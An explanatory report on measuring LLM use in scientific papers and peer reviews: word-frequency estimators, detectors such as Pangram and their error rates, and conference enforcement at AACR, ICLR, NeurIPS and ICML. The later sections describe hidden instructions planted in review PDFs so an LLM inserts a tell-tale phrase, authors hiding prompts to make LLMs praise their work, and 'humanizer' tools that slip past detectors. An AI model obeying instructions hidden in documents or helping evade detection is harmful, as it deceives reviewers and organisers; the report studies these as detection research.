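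The estimates for full papers in 2025 also varied by the country of the first author's institution. They were 85% for South Korea, 82% for China and 80% for Taiwan, compared with 39% for the United States and 28% for the United Kingdom. The combined estimate was 37% for countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% for all others.

Authors writing in a second language have more reason to use an LLM, but some of the difference may come from the method. Kobak and colleagues suggested that native speakers might use LLMs just as often but be better at noticing and removing the unnatural words. Native speakers also used many of the markers before LLMs existed, which makes the estimates for them fragile. In 2022, 91% of British papers already contained at least one word from the set used for the country comparison, and by 2025 the figure was 95%. With 2022 as the baseline, this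 rise of four points out of a possible nine implies LLM use of about 44%. Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate of 28% is lower because they expected the share to keep rising even without LLMs.

### Why estimates for 2024 range from 12% to 52%

Earlier excess-vocabulary studies estimated LLM use in 2024 at between 12% and 16%, far below Holzwarth and colleagues' 52% for full papers. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) gives the low end of that range. Gray searched the full text of papers from all disciplines in the Dimensions database for eight marker words, such as "crucial" and "pivotal". In 2024, 1,580,170 papers contained at least two of these words, which was 731,471 more than expected. This excess was 12.2% of all papers that year.

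As a check, Gray ran the same search for "red", "blue" and "yellow", which LLMs are unlikely to overuse. The surplus was 0.6% for papers with at least one of these words and slightly negative for papers with two, so the growth in marker words was not just a result of the database indexing more text.

Gray's 12.2% is the simple surplus, like the 17% for "these". Dividing it by the share of papers not expected to contain two markers raises it only to about 14%. Using only eight words lowers the estimate much more, because an LLM can edit a paper without adding two of them. Gray's baseline was also cautious, since it assumed that the words would have kept spreading at the fastest rate seen in any year from 2017 to 2022. If their use had stayed at its 2022 level, the surplus would have been about 15%.

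Estimates also depend on whether a study covers abstracts or full papers. Kobak and colleagues estimated LLM use in at least 14% of PubMed abstracts from 2024. Holzwarth and colleagues used larger word sets on a similar collection and estimated 31% for abstracts, and 52% when they counted LLM use anywhere in the paper.

Siler's *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (*PNAS*, 2026) falls between these extremes. Siler scored 7.3 million articles from Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI and PLoS by how often they used 228 words that had spread rapidly after 2022. Siler estimated LLM influence from how little the distribution of scores overlapped with the distribution before LLMs, which gave 12% of articles in 2023, 36% in 2024 and 57% in 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues argue that these estimates are too low because the method assumes that human and LLM-assisted articles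 never have the same score. An LLM-edited article that uses few of the 228 words can score the same as a human one. Siler's articles also came from many fields, so the difference from the biomedical figure of 77% for 2025 isn't all due to method.

Even studies of the same archive can produce very different numbers. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, calculated the fraction of LLM-like writing in each paper in PubMed Central. The average rose from 5% in 2021, when it must have been almost entirely error, to 19% in 2025. This is consistent with the 77%, which counts papers with any LLM writing. If LLMs had written a quarter of the text in each of those papers, they would have written about 19% of all the text.

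### Peer reviews at AI conferences

More recent studies of peer review have applied the mixture estimator to individual reviews. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) counted a document as LLM-assisted if its estimated α was above 15%. In the latest ICLR conference it examined, 3.31% of papers and 26.65% of reviews were above this threshold, and the share of reviews had almost doubled in a year.

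*Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classed 9,775 reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025 as LLM-assisted, about 15% of those collected. For NeurIPS 2023 and 2024, the figure was 5,884 reviews, or 18.5%. The ICLR figure is lower than Sharma and colleagues', probably because it includes an earlier year, when fewer reviewers used LLMs, and because Wu and colleagues counted any review that contained none of a list of words LLMs favour as human, even if it was LLM-assisted.

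These percentages are shares of reviews, so they aren't directly comparable with Liang and colleagues' 10.6% of sentences at ICLR 2024. Applying a 15% threshold also turns the mixture estimator into a detector for single documents, and like all such detectors, it produces false alarms. A single review contains too few sentences for a precise estimate of α, so some human reviews will exceed the threshold by chance.

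### Changing vocabulary, new models and avoided words

Holzwarth and colleagues describe their approach as "assumption-free" but acknowledge that it depends on knowing how people would have written without LLMs. By December 2025, their prediction of this extended three years beyond the data it was based on. If people who never use an LLM pick up words that LLMs use unusually often from what they read, the method counts them as users.

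A small change in human vocabulary could have a large effect on the estimate. In the invented example with 100 marker words, 86.7% of human documents contain a marker. If that share rose to 90% and nobody used an LLM, the method would estimate LLM use at 25%.

Holzwarth and colleagues cite some evidence that people have begun to copy LLM vocabulary in speech, but they expect such changes to be smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing. They note that their results broadly agree with surveys, including one by Wiley in which over 70% of respondents used LLMs for help with writing in mid-2025. This agreement is modest support, because surveys measure the share of people who use LLMs rather than the share of papers, and a paper with six authors counts if only one of them used an LLM.

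Word frequencies also shift when research topics change. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) compared papers on language processing from 2020–2022 with those from mid-2023 to 2024 and found that 13% of the words that appeared in both periods had become significantly more or less frequent. "Comprehensive" became more common and "good" less common, which looks like the influence of LLMs. But "prompt" also became more common, because researchers had started studying prompts. Kobak and colleagues limited this problem by leaving topic-specific words off their list, but changes in human style could still affect the frequency of the words that remain.

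Newer models may also overuse different words. Liang and colleagues found that an estimator built on GPT-3.5 text also worked on GPT-4 text, but those two models came out within months of each other. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and acknowledged that they might miss some use of other models, such as Claude and Gemini. Excess-vocabulary methods don't require researchers to guess which model people used, but their word lists can become dated. Holzwarth and colleagues based their list on changes in word use in 2024, so it would miss some documents written with a later model that no longer overused those words.

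Writers have learned which words suggest LLM use. Several studies publicised the most distinctive markers early in 2024. According to Gray, some of these words then stopped spreading or declined, while less well-known markers continued to rise. Gray therefore chose words that had not been affected. Words that LLMs use less than people do may be harder to disguise, because restoring a natural number of uses of "is" means rewriting sentences, while "delves" is easy to delete. In Geng and Trotta's experiment, GPT-3.5 reduced the use of "is" by 14% and "are" by 17% in computer science abstracts, and both words became more than 10% rarer in real abstracts during 2023.

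The estimates fall if writers avoid marker words or if newer models make the word list out of date, and rise if people adopt LLM vocabulary in their own writing. Holzwarth and colleagues don't know whether copying or avoidance has the stronger effect on human vocabulary. The standard error of 3 points on their 89% estimate doesn't include this uncertainty, so the true margin must be wider.

Researchers could measure the drift directly by collecting new writing from people who could not have used an LLM, such as essays from supervised exams without internet access. Exam essays differ from journal articles, so researchers would need to compare the new essays with exam essays from before 2023. If marker words had become more common in the exam essays too, they could raise the baseline accordingly.

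### Edited prose and undisclosed use

Word frequencies can reveal that an LLM changed a paper's prose, but not whether it helped with the ideas or analysis. If a scientist did all the research alone and had an LLM translate the paper from Korean, the translation would contain many marker words. The 32% figure for Methods excerpts therefore doesn't mean that LLMs designed or carried out a third of the methods.

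Word counts also cannot show whether authors disclosed their LLM use. The 89% includes papers that acknowledge an LLM. It also includes many whose authors used one only for copyediting, and according to Gray, the most widely accepted position is that copyediting needs no disclosure.

Suppose that 5% of the papers in December 2025 declared LLM help with the writing. At least 84% would then contain undeclared LLM-edited text. If three quarters of those papers had used an LLM only to correct the English, 21% of all papers would have broken a disclosure rule that exempts copyediting. If only a quarter had, 63% would have broken it. The marker words could be the same in both cases, so researchers would have to ask the authors or examine their drafts to tell which was true.

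## Detectors that classify single documents

A detector classifies each document separately, whereas a word-frequency estimator gives one figure for a whole collection of texts. An editor can therefore check which of the flagged manuscripts came with a declaration of AI use, and researchers can count the flagged documents to estimate prevalence. Some organisations also reject a person's work because of a detector's score, which requires much more accuracy than estimating prevalence does.

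### From windows of text to a score

Many detectors are classifiers trained on texts labelled as human or AI to tell the two apart by their wording. Others measure how predictable a text is to a language model, since LLMs tend to choose more predictable words than people do. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used one detector of each type to study web pages.

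Pangram, a classifier made by the New York company Pangram Labs, produced the figures in all three of the main cases below. NeurIPS (2026) explained how Pangram works when it announced that it would reject papers partly on Pangram's evidence. By default, Pangram cuts a text into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text. It flags windows with a probability above 0.75. The document's score is the percentage of its windows that are flagged, so a 6,000-word paper with 18 of its 20 windows flagged scores 90%.

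A score of 100% doesn't mean that AI wrote every word. If an LLM wrote 100 words in every 300, Pangram might flag every window, although a human wrote two thirds of the text. A score of 90% also doesn't mean that there is a 90% chance the paper is AI-written.

A detector's verdict can depend on how much text it is given. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist deBoer (2026) describes an accusation of AI use based on a section of about 300 words that Pangram had classed as 100% AI. When deBoer, who says no AI was involved, entered the whole 5,000-word essay, Pangram classed it as 100% human. It also classed smaller pieces of the disputed section as human.

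Errors can also arise before the detector runs. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), Pangram's documentation for version 4.1 warns that text extracted from PDFs can contain faults, and says the tool isn't meant for reference lists or AI translations. Researchers should remove the references and use the original text file where they can.

### Correcting the flagged share

In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector on the plain text of 46,500 abstracts, 46,021 methods sections and 29,544 reviewer comments submitted to the 10 journals of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) from 2021 to 2024. The detector flagged 23% of abstracts submitted in 2024. It also flagged 0.22% of those submitted before October 2022, when ChatGPT did not yet exist, which gives an estimate of its false positive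 rate.

Flags come from AI documents that the detector catches and from human documents that it flags by mistake. If π is the share of documents made with AI, then

flagged share = π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate

Solving for π gives the corrected estimate:

estimate of π = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

With an assumed recall of 80%, the estimate for abstracts is (0.23 − 0.0022) / (0.80 − 0.0022), or about 29%. The same calculation works for the other texts.

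| Text | Flagged before ChatGPT | Flagged in 2024 | Estimate at 80% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.22% (40 of 18,467) | 23% (2,749 of 11,959) | 29% |
| Methods sections | 0.07% (13 of 18,303) | 10% (1,209 of 11,875) | 13% |
| Reviewer comments | 0.03% (4 of 12,908) | 4.8% (348 of 7,211) | 6% |

The algebra is the same as in randomized response, with a flag in place of a "yes". In randomized response the researcher sets the error rates by choosing the coin or die, but here the researcher has to measure them. Recall is much harder to measure than the false positive rate, because many abstracts predate LLMs and so certainly had no LLM help, but there is no comparable collection of abstracts that certainly did.

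The estimate for abstracts depends heavily on the recall assumed.

| Assumed recall | Estimated share of 2024 abstracts with AI text |
|---|---|
| 100% | 23% |
| 97% | 24% |
| 80% | 29% |
| 64% | 36% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 23% | 100% |

By comparison, raising the false positive rate from 0.22% to 1% would lower the 29% estimate by less than one point. With nearly 12,000 abstracts, the standard error from chance alone is about half a point.

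### What recall to assume

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026), an independent audit from August 2026, tested Pangram on LLM rewrites of 642 published abstracts from four fields. In one version the LLM, Gemini 3 Flash, improved the prose of the existing abstract, and in another it wrote a new abstract from the article. Pangram caught about 97% of the new abstracts. It caught 64% of the improved ones when the original dated from 2013–2015, and 80% when it dated from 2023–2025. Some of the later originals may already have contained LLM text, so 64% is probably the better estimate of how often Pangram catches human writing that an LLM has polished.

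If half of the AACR authors who used AI had an LLM write the abstract and the other half had it polish their own draft, recall would be about 80%. Nobody knows the real proportions. Karr and colleagues also tested only one LLM, and probably used a later version of Pangram than AACR did. A cautious researcher would report a range, such as 24% to 36%, rather than just 29%.

Even that range holds only if authors don't try to evade detection. Karr and colleagues ran the LLM-written abstracts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to get it past detectors. Pangram and its competitor GPTZero then flagged at most 4% of them. If one in ten AI users at AACR had used such a program, average recall would fall from 80% to about 72%, and the estimate would rise to 32%.

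Recall also depends on what counts as AI text. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a comparison of detectors, counts any human text that has passed through an LLM as AI prose, including the lightest edits in its test set, which changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only after the editing passes a threshold. If a detector labels a human abstract with a few LLM corrections as human, that result is a miss under the first definition but correct under the second. Anyone using a published recall figure should check that it refers to the same kind of AI use as the estimand.

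A detector's false positive rate on old texts may not hold for new ones. In Karr and colleagues' sample, Pangram flagged none of the 306 abstracts from 2013–2015 but 14.9% of the 336 from 2023–2025. The rate for the newer abstracts ranged from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology. Many of the flagged authors may have used an LLM, but some of the flags are mistakes if people have started to write more like LLMs, or if theologians' prose resembles LLM prose more than chemists' does. *Frontier models need only one text* also found that supposedly human writing was flagged more often when it was newer, and could not rule out undisclosed AI use as the cause.

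Visokay and colleagues accounted for these doubts in their estimate. They combined two detectors with labelled test texts and web pages from before 2022. They let the error rates change after 2022 and vary with factors such as language and, for false positives, page length and type of site. One detector caught just 15% of AI text in a test on languages other than English, so they ran it only on pages containing English. They estimated that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. The interval includes uncertainty about the detectors, so it is wider than one based on sampling error alone.

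### Declarations and a ban at the cancer journals

*AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) reports that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed AI use to the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), although it required them to. The association then examined 7,177 manuscripts submitted between January and June 2025. The detector Pangram flagged 36% of the abstracts, but authors disclosed AI use in only 9% of all submissions.

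Some authors who disclosed AI use may not have had their abstracts flagged, for example because they used AI only in another part of the paper, so at least 27% of manuscripts had a flagged abstract and no disclosure. With 80% recall, about 45% of the abstracts contained AI text, so authors failed to disclose it on at least 36% of manuscripts. Flags outnumbered disclosures 4 to 1, compared with the 40 to 1 that He and Bu estimated from published papers. The difference is probably partly because AACR asks every author directly.

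The detector could not distinguish AI writing from AI editing or translation, so these figures don't show how much authors relied on AI. But unless most of AACR's authors believed that the rule exempted language help, they disclosed far less than it required.

The flagged share of 2024 abstracts ranged from 12% at one journal to 33% at another. Authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to submit AI text. Such comparisons assume that recall is the same in both groups. If English speakers mostly ask an LLM for light polishing while others have it translate or rewrite whole passages, the detector would miss more of the English speakers' use, which would exaggerate the difference.

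In late 2023, AACR barred reviewers from using generative AI. Flagged reviewer comments fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of that year. This is a drop of 26%, not the more than 50% that Evanko and Di Natale report, and two counts that small could easily differ by 12 through chance. The number then rose to an average of 87 a quarter in 2024. The ban may have had a small effect for a few months, or none. Briefly's *AI tool detects LLM-generated text in research papers and peer reviews* quotes the publisher as calling the increase "disconcerting" and saying that it intended to screen all incoming manuscripts and reviews.

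### Reviews at ICLR 2026

Pangram's most widely quoted result comes from its maker, Pangram Labs. An author who suspected that some of his ICLR reviews were AI-generated offered a bounty for an analysis, and in November 2025 the company examined all of the roughly 75,800 reviews for the 2026 conference. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that 15,899 were fully AI-generated and that over half showed some AI involvement. The company sells AI detection, and Emi's article ends by urging conferences and publishers to adopt it.

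Emi used a new model that sorts texts into five categories, from fully human, through three degrees of AI editing, to fully AI-generated. As a check, Emi ran it on reviews from 2022. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* reports that there were over 10,000 of them. The model classed none as fully AI-generated and 12 as AI-edited.

This check makes it very unlikely that ordinary human reviews account for much of the 21%. Even a false positive rate of 1% would lower the figure only to about 20%. However, the 2022 reviews include neither fully AI-generated reviews nor human-written reviews that an LLM heavily edited, so they cannot be used to test how well the model separates the two. If a reviewer gave an LLM two pages of notes and asked for a polished review, the result might be classified as either. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) analysed the same labels in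 *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, and at one point describe the 21% as reviews "generated or heavily edited by LLMs". That reading is safer, and the difference matters because ICLR's rules allowed reviewers to use an LLM for spelling and grammar.

Abdulhai and colleagues found that the flagged reviews gave less weight to a paper's clarity and significance and scored papers one point higher on average. Pangram's own analysis found a smaller gap, with averages of 4.4 for fully AI-generated reviews and 4.1 for human ones. The higher scores suggest that some reviewers used LLMs for part of the judgement as well as the wording, but it may also be that reviewers short of time both use LLMs more and mark more generously.

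Pangram also ran its detector on about 19,500 papers submitted to the conference. It judged 61% to be mostly human-written and flagged more than half of the text in 9%. ICLR had already removed some fully AI-generated papers, so the 9% is probably slightly too low. Plagiarism Today reports that a reviewer had five papers to assess in two weeks. This workload may help explain why AI text was more common in reviews than in papers.

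### Position papers at NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. In 2026 the track's chairs required authors to write these papers substantially themselves, to use AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes", and to state how they had used it. The chairs then ran Pangram on the roughly 970 submissions and found that 42.7% scored at least 90%.

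The comparison groups were papers from other tracks and years, and papers accepted at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing whose papers resemble position papers.

| Papers | Number | Scoring at least 50% | Scoring at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% |
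| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 159 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The FAccT papers from 2022 predate ChatGPT, so they served as a check on whether Pangram mistakes this style of argument for AI writing, and it did not. The low figure for 2025 is less informative, because those papers had passed review and a pool of submissions might have contained many more flagged papers.

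The chairs worried that a window of 300 words might be flagged because of a few AI sentences, so they reran Pangram with windows of about 100 words. The share scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Smaller windows locate AI text more precisely but give the detector less evidence. To measure the loss, the chairs had ChatGPT write ten position papers. All ten scored 100% with the default windows, but only seven reached 90% with the 100-word windows the chairs ultimately chose, and none did with 50-word windows.

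Correcting for recall does not reconcile the two results. If 70% of fully AI-written papers reach 90% with the smaller windows, and no others do, the 12.7% implies that about 18% of submissions were fully AI-written. With the default windows, where recall was 100%, the estimate stays at 42.7%. Ten papers are too few to estimate recall precisely, but even if it were about 35% with the smaller windows, the lowest plausible figure, the 18% estimate would rise only to 36%. The likelier explanation is that many submissions mixed human and AI sentences throughout. Such a paper can have AI text in nearly every 300-word window but not in nearly every 100-word window. The two percentages therefore measure different things, and neither is simply the share of papers that AI wrote.

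The chairs also tested which uses of AI would trigger a flag. They took a 100-word passage from each of ten 2022 FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 alter it. Pangram flagged none of the passages after proofreading or copyediting, and none after heavier changes that the chairs considered borderline, such as restructuring or translation. It did flag uses that clearly broke the policy, such as having the LLM write a passage from a one-sentence plan. When the LLM completed a partly human-written passage, Pangram never flagged it if the LLM had written 20% or less.

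On this evidence, the chairs rejected 178 papers (18.4%) without the usual right of appeal:

| Score with smaller windows | Other evidence | Papers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None needed | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author had several solo papers in the track, or another rejected paper | 79 |
| At least 50% | The authors had denied using AI or declared nothing | 22 |

Another 123 papers, with scores from 80% to just under 90%, faced rejection unless their authors could show that they had followed the policy. They had until 15 June to submit a version history with a draft from before the AI edits and an analysis showing that the AI had added no new substance. NeurIPS does not appear to have published the outcomes.

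To justify being strict, the chairs argued that AI-written text often reads smoothly but departs from what the authors meant, that submitting it leaves unpaid reviewers to do the checking, and that it is unclear who deserves credit for the argument. They accepted that careful authors who use AI heavily are often indistinguishable from careless ones. But they thought authors should have to prove they were careful, because the conference could not investigate every case.

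That is a reasonable argument for putting the burden of proof on authors, but it does not show whether the cut-offs were right. That depends on how often papers with a given score have broken the rule. To calibrate the cut-offs, the chairs would have needed many papers with known histories, some only copyedited and others largely AI-written. They had ten short passages for each use. If Pangram flagged 20% of heavily copyedited passages, it would still flag none in a sample of ten about one time in nine.

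Karr and colleagues' audit makes this concern more serious. They had an LLM improve abstracts that people had written, and Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the results. It flagged none of the chairs' borderline passages, though some were just as heavily edited. The studies used different LLMs, prompts and versions of Pangram, and the chairs' passages were shorter than most abstracts, and shorter AI text is harder to detect. Position papers polished throughout by an LLM might therefore be flagged more often than the chairs' test suggests. Requiring 90% of the windows to be flagged offers some protection, but less than it seems to, because an author who polishes one paragraph with an LLM has probably polished the others in the same way.

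The evidence was probably strongest against authors who had denied any AI use. Even permitted AI copyediting would contradict their declaration, so the relevant error rate is the one for human prose that AI has not edited, which is very low. The evidence was weaker where the chairs relied on an author's other rejected paper. If Pangram had misclassified one paper because of the author's style, it was likely to misclassify the other too, so two high scores from the same author are not independent evidence.

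### Estimating a group and accusing a person

A false positive rate that barely affects a prevalence estimate can still make it unsafe to accuse individuals. AACR's detector flagged 348 of 7,211 reviewer comments in 2024. At its measured false positive rate of 0.03%, about two of the 348 were human-written. If the rate had risen to 1% because reviewers' own writing had changed, the corrected prevalence would fall only from 6.0% to 4.8%, but about 69 of the flagged comments, or one in five, would be human-written.

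| False positive rate | Estimated prevalence | Human comments among the 348 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 6.0% | 2 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 69 |

Most audits are too small to tell these two cases apart. When a detector makes no mistakes on n human texts, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no false positives for Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts, so either detector's rate could be as high as 1.5%. Karr and colleagues found none in 306 old abstracts, so the rate could still be about 1%. Emi gives Pangram's overall rate as 1 in 10,000, and confirming that would take about 30,000 human texts without an error. AACR's sample was large enough to reveal a difference. Its detector flagged about one in 460 old abstracts, or one in 2,600 counting only scores of 0.9 or more.

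An average can also hide large differences between writers. Karr and colleagues found that texts with more long words and academic vocabulary scored higher, but they pooled human and AI texts, so they could not show that these features cause false positives. In *Pangram is not an oracle*, Emily (2026) asks what we can infer from a tool's measured accuracy about its output on a single text. Measured accuracy is how often the tool is right across the texts in the test. A writer whose natural style resembles an LLM's may face a much higher risk of a false flag than the test average, and has no way of knowing it.

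The risk of falsely flagging someone also rises with the number of texts they submit. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. In 2025, 56% of applicants had at least one essay flagged as mainly AI-written, although all had signed a statement that they had not used generative AI. Each applicant wrote five essays, so a false positive rate of 1% per essay would flag almost 5% of honest applicants if the errors were independent. This risk was small here, because GPTZero flagged virtually none of the essays from before ChatGPT. The 56% is more likely to be too low, since Isley and colleagues counted only confident verdicts and ignored essays that mixed human and AI writing.

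A false flag also does more harm when a detector is used to judge a single document than when it is used in a survey. In a survey of 12,000 abstracts, one false flag changes the estimate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience said that a prospective client had turned down a sample she wrote herself because several detectors had flagged it. Authors who did use AI also face unequal risks of accusation. In Karr and colleagues' tests, an author who openly used an LLM to improve an abstract was far more likely to be flagged than one who had an LLM write the abstract and then ran the text through a humanizer.

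A human reader's second opinion adds only a little. Isley and colleagues asked admissions staff to judge essays, about half of which GPTZero had classed as AI-written. GPTZero had also classed as AI-written 68% of the essays that staff thought more likely to be AI-written, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Drafts and version histories are better evidence, though honest authors may not have kept them.

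ICLR used detectors only to decide which papers and reviews its area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewing, should examine. It acted only if the chairs found concrete evidence of a violation, such as false claims or references to articles that do not exist. An invented reference is a fault whoever wrote it, so the penalty does not depend on the detector being right. But this approach is unlikely to catch a reviewer who lets an LLM write the whole review and checks that the references are real.

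## Marks planted in documents or in AI output

A detector that judges wording can mistake a person who writes like an LLM for someone who used one. Planted marks avoid this error because they do not depend on style. An organisation can hide an instruction in a document so that an LLM given the document will write a particular rare phrase. The LLM's provider can also put a faint statistical pattern into all of its output. Hidden instructions give strong evidence against individuals but a poor estimate of prevalence. A provider's pattern can instead be designed to estimate prevalence well, while giving only weak evidence against individuals.

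### A hidden instruction and a rare phrase

Conference organisers send reviewers each paper as a PDF, and a reviewer who wants an LLM's opinion usually uploads that file. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) hid an instruction in such PDFs for the LLM to include a certain phrase in its review. The most reliable phrase was a citation of a nonexistent article, with a random surname and year. In the best version of the test, the fake citation appeared in 98.6% of LLM-written reviews.

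A human reviewer could also write the phrase by coincidence. To control that risk, the organisers draw the phrase at random from a long list, separately for each review. If a human review contains k of the W phrases on the list, the chance that it contains the one drawn for it is k/W. This is true whatever the reviewer's style, because the draw doesn't depend on it.

Even a small chance of a false match per review can produce many false accusations. One of the lists had 1,000 uncommon technical terms, and the average ICLR 2021 review, written before ChatGPT, contained 4.6 of them. A term picked at random from the list would therefore appear in about 0.46% of such reviews, which would mean about 46 false accusations across 10,022 reviews.

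Organisers therefore need to control the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of falsely accusing at least one person in the whole set. The usual method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error equally among the reviews. With a limit of 1% and 10,022 reviews, each review may have a false-match chance of at most about one in a million. The list of invented references has 109,989 entries, so a review that contains one of them has a false-match chance of one in 109,989. That is above the limit for a single review, so the corrected test could never flag anyone.

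Equal division wastes most of the permitted error on reviews that contain no listed phrase and so can't match by chance. Rao and colleagues add up the possible coincidences instead:

chance of at least one false accusation ≤ total appearances of listed phrases in all reviews / number of phrases on the list

The invented references appeared about 320 times in the ICLR 2021 reviews, counting each phrase once per review that contained it, so the chance of any false accusation was at most 320/109,989, or 0.3%. That is within the 1% limit, so the organisers could flag every review that contained its own phrase.

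When the total is too high, the organisers set aside the reviews with the most listed phrases, or the phrases that appear most often, until it is low enough. They must do this before looking up which phrase they drew for each review, so that the draw stays independent of what they set aside. Rao and colleagues mixed 100 marked LLM reviews into the ICLR 2021 set. The test caught all of them with a 1% limit and 92 with a 0.1% limit, for which they had set aside 22 phrases. It flagged no human reviews at either limit.

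The guarantee covers only matches that occur by chance. A reviewer who notices the hidden text and quotes it would also produce a match, so someone has to read every flagged review.

### ICML 2026

ICML used this method to enforce a ban on LLMs that applied to only some of its reviewers. The others worked under a permissive policy, which let them use an LLM to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to list the paper's strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors, or outline or draft the review. Authors could require the ban for their own papers, and they did so for 29.4% of papers in the main track. Reviewers stated which policy they preferred, and the organisers did not impose the ban on anyone who strongly preferred the permissive policy. ICML warned that breaking either policy could lead to the rejection of a reviewer's own submissions.

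For each paper, Agarwal and colleagues drew two phrases from a dictionary of 170,000, and a review matched only if it contained both. They calculated a 0.0001 probability of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban across the whole conference. That figure is plausible if the average review contained about eight dictionary phrases. Eight phrases make 28 pairs, so the roughly 53,000 reviews would contain about 1.5 million pairs, or about 0.0001 of the 14.4 billion that the organisers could have drawn.

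The test flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, and a person checked each flagged review. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work. ICML rejected the 497 papers tied to them, about 2% of all submissions, and deleted the flagged reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers who had used an LLM in more than half of their reviews from the reviewer pool and deleted all their reviews.

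Agarwal and colleagues described the 795 reviews as about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews under the permissive policy, where the ban did not apply. Kim and colleagues report about 53,000 reviews written under the ban, which makes the share 1.5%. About 63% of reviewers, or roughly 11,000 people, were under the ban, so the test caught 4.6% of them.

Even these figures are a floor, because

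share flagged = share of reviews made with an LLM × chance that the test catches such a review

The test works only when a reviewer gives the LLM the file and submits its wording largely unchanged. The LLM must also follow the hidden instruction, which most leading LLMs did more than 80% of the time shortly before the submission deadline. If the test missed only the remaining 20%, fewer than 2% of the reviews would have broken the ban. But in Kim and colleagues' survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted LLM use, and the test had caught none of them. If the respondents were typical, about 26% of all reviewers under the ban broke it, and the test caught roughly one in six of them. If some respondents lied, it caught a smaller share.

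The organisers also ran the test on about 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy. It flagged 2.9% of them, and the organisers punished nobody for these. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under this policy said they had used an LLM, so the test flags few reviews even where nearly everyone admits to using one.

Among reviewers with permission to use LLMs, the catch rate works out to about 3.2% (2.9 divided by 91.5). If the same rate held under the ban, the 1.5% flagged there would imply LLM use in 47% of reviews. That is close to Pangram's 48% for papers under the ban, but the agreement is weak support because the catch rate could differ severalfold between the two groups. Reviewers who break a ban may take more care than those with permission, or they may hand the whole review to an LLM because any use is already a violation.

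A match also doesn't show whether the AI use was allowed. Of the reviewers under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted doing something it prohibited. If they left the planted phrases in, the test couldn't distinguish their reviews from those of reviewers who had only asked for polishing.

### Is a covert test fair?

NeurIPS hid instructions in its papers later in 2026, and some reviewers objected publicly. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, who criticised "a trap that presumes bad faith" because reviewing depends on goodwill. Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called the method a "poor mechanism" and said that using it blames reviewers for wider problems in peer review.

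Covert tests can also hurt authors, because a reviewer who finds hidden text can't easily tell who put it there. Some authors hide instructions in their own papers to make an LLM praise the work. An ICML 2025 statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, calls this misconduct but accepts hidden prompts that detect LLM use. Auer blamed the authors and rejected the first paper he reviewed, then reversed his decision when he found similar text in a second. NeurIPS said it was telling reviewers who noticed the prompts not to penalise the papers, but this doesn't help a paper if its reviewer notices the prompt and never asks about it.

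Shah, who helped devise the test and was ICML's scientific integrity chair, told The Transmitter that ICML's approach had "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of pasted reviews, but he gave no figures. Agarwal and colleagues stressed that the reviewers had agreed to the ban. They also appealed to the trust that authors place in reviewers.

ICML's case is strong on the rule itself, because reviewers had a say in their policy and knew the possible penalty. But agreeing to a rule isn't the same as agreeing to a secret test of it, and rejecting a paper also punishes co-authors who had no part in the review. A line in the reviewing policy saying that organisers may add hidden text would answer much of the objection, and it would have stopped Auer from blaming the authors. It would also make some reviewers more careful, which is a serious problem for researchers who want to count LLM use,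 though not for organisers who want to deter it.

Accusing a reviewer on the basis of a planted phrase also requires that the phrase was drawn at random. The phrases at NeurIPS included "The claims of the paper", which many people would write without AI. Atito found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. If the phrases were also the same, the guarantee that Rao and colleagues proved would not apply.

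### Limits of hidden instructions

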